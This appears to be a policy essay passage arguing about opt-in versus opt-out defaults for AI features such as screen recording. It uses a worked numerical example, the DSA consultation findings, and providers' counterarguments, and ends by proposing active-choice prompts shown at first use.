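The main argument for this is that many people keep whatever setting they start with, so the law should favour the default that does less damage. Suppose 60 of 100 users would want a feature and 40 wouldn't, and that one in ten people with the wrong setting changes it. If the feature is on by default, 36 people keep something they don't want. If it is off, 54 go without something they would have liked.

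In this example, opt-out leaves fewer people with the wrong setting, but opt-in is still better if having an unwanted feature is more than 1.5 times as bad as missing a wanted one (54 ÷ 36). That is unlikely for a translation button but quite plausible for screen recording. A user who missed out on recording can turn it on later, but recordings can leak private information such as medical letters, and a leak can't be undone.

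Providers reply that people like personalised products. The public consultation before the DSA drew 2,863 responses. Ruohonen (2023) analysed answers to it in *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* and found that many individuals didn't want algorithms to recommend things to them, while many companies thought consumers "are interested in personalization". Neither group's answers reliably show what most people want, since the individuals had chosen to respond and the companies had money at stake.

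The providers' stronger argument is that under opt-in, people miss useful features they would have accepted. For example, far more ChatGPT subscribers used a reasoning model once they no longer had to select it. A provider may also withdraw a product instead of asking for consent, as Meta and Google both did with political adverts in the EU when the new rules arrived.

Opt-in also gives providers a reason to keep asking until people say yes. Article 25 of the DSA allows the Commission to issue guidelines on platforms that repeatedly ask for a choice the user has already made. A law on AI features would need a similar rule that covered browsers and phones as well as platforms.

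For a few sensitive features, requiring an active choice would address much of the providers' objection, because everyone would hear about the feature and nobody would get it by default. Both answers would have to be equally easy to give, as the EDPB recommends for feeds. The question should also appear when the person first tries to use the feature, not during set-up.
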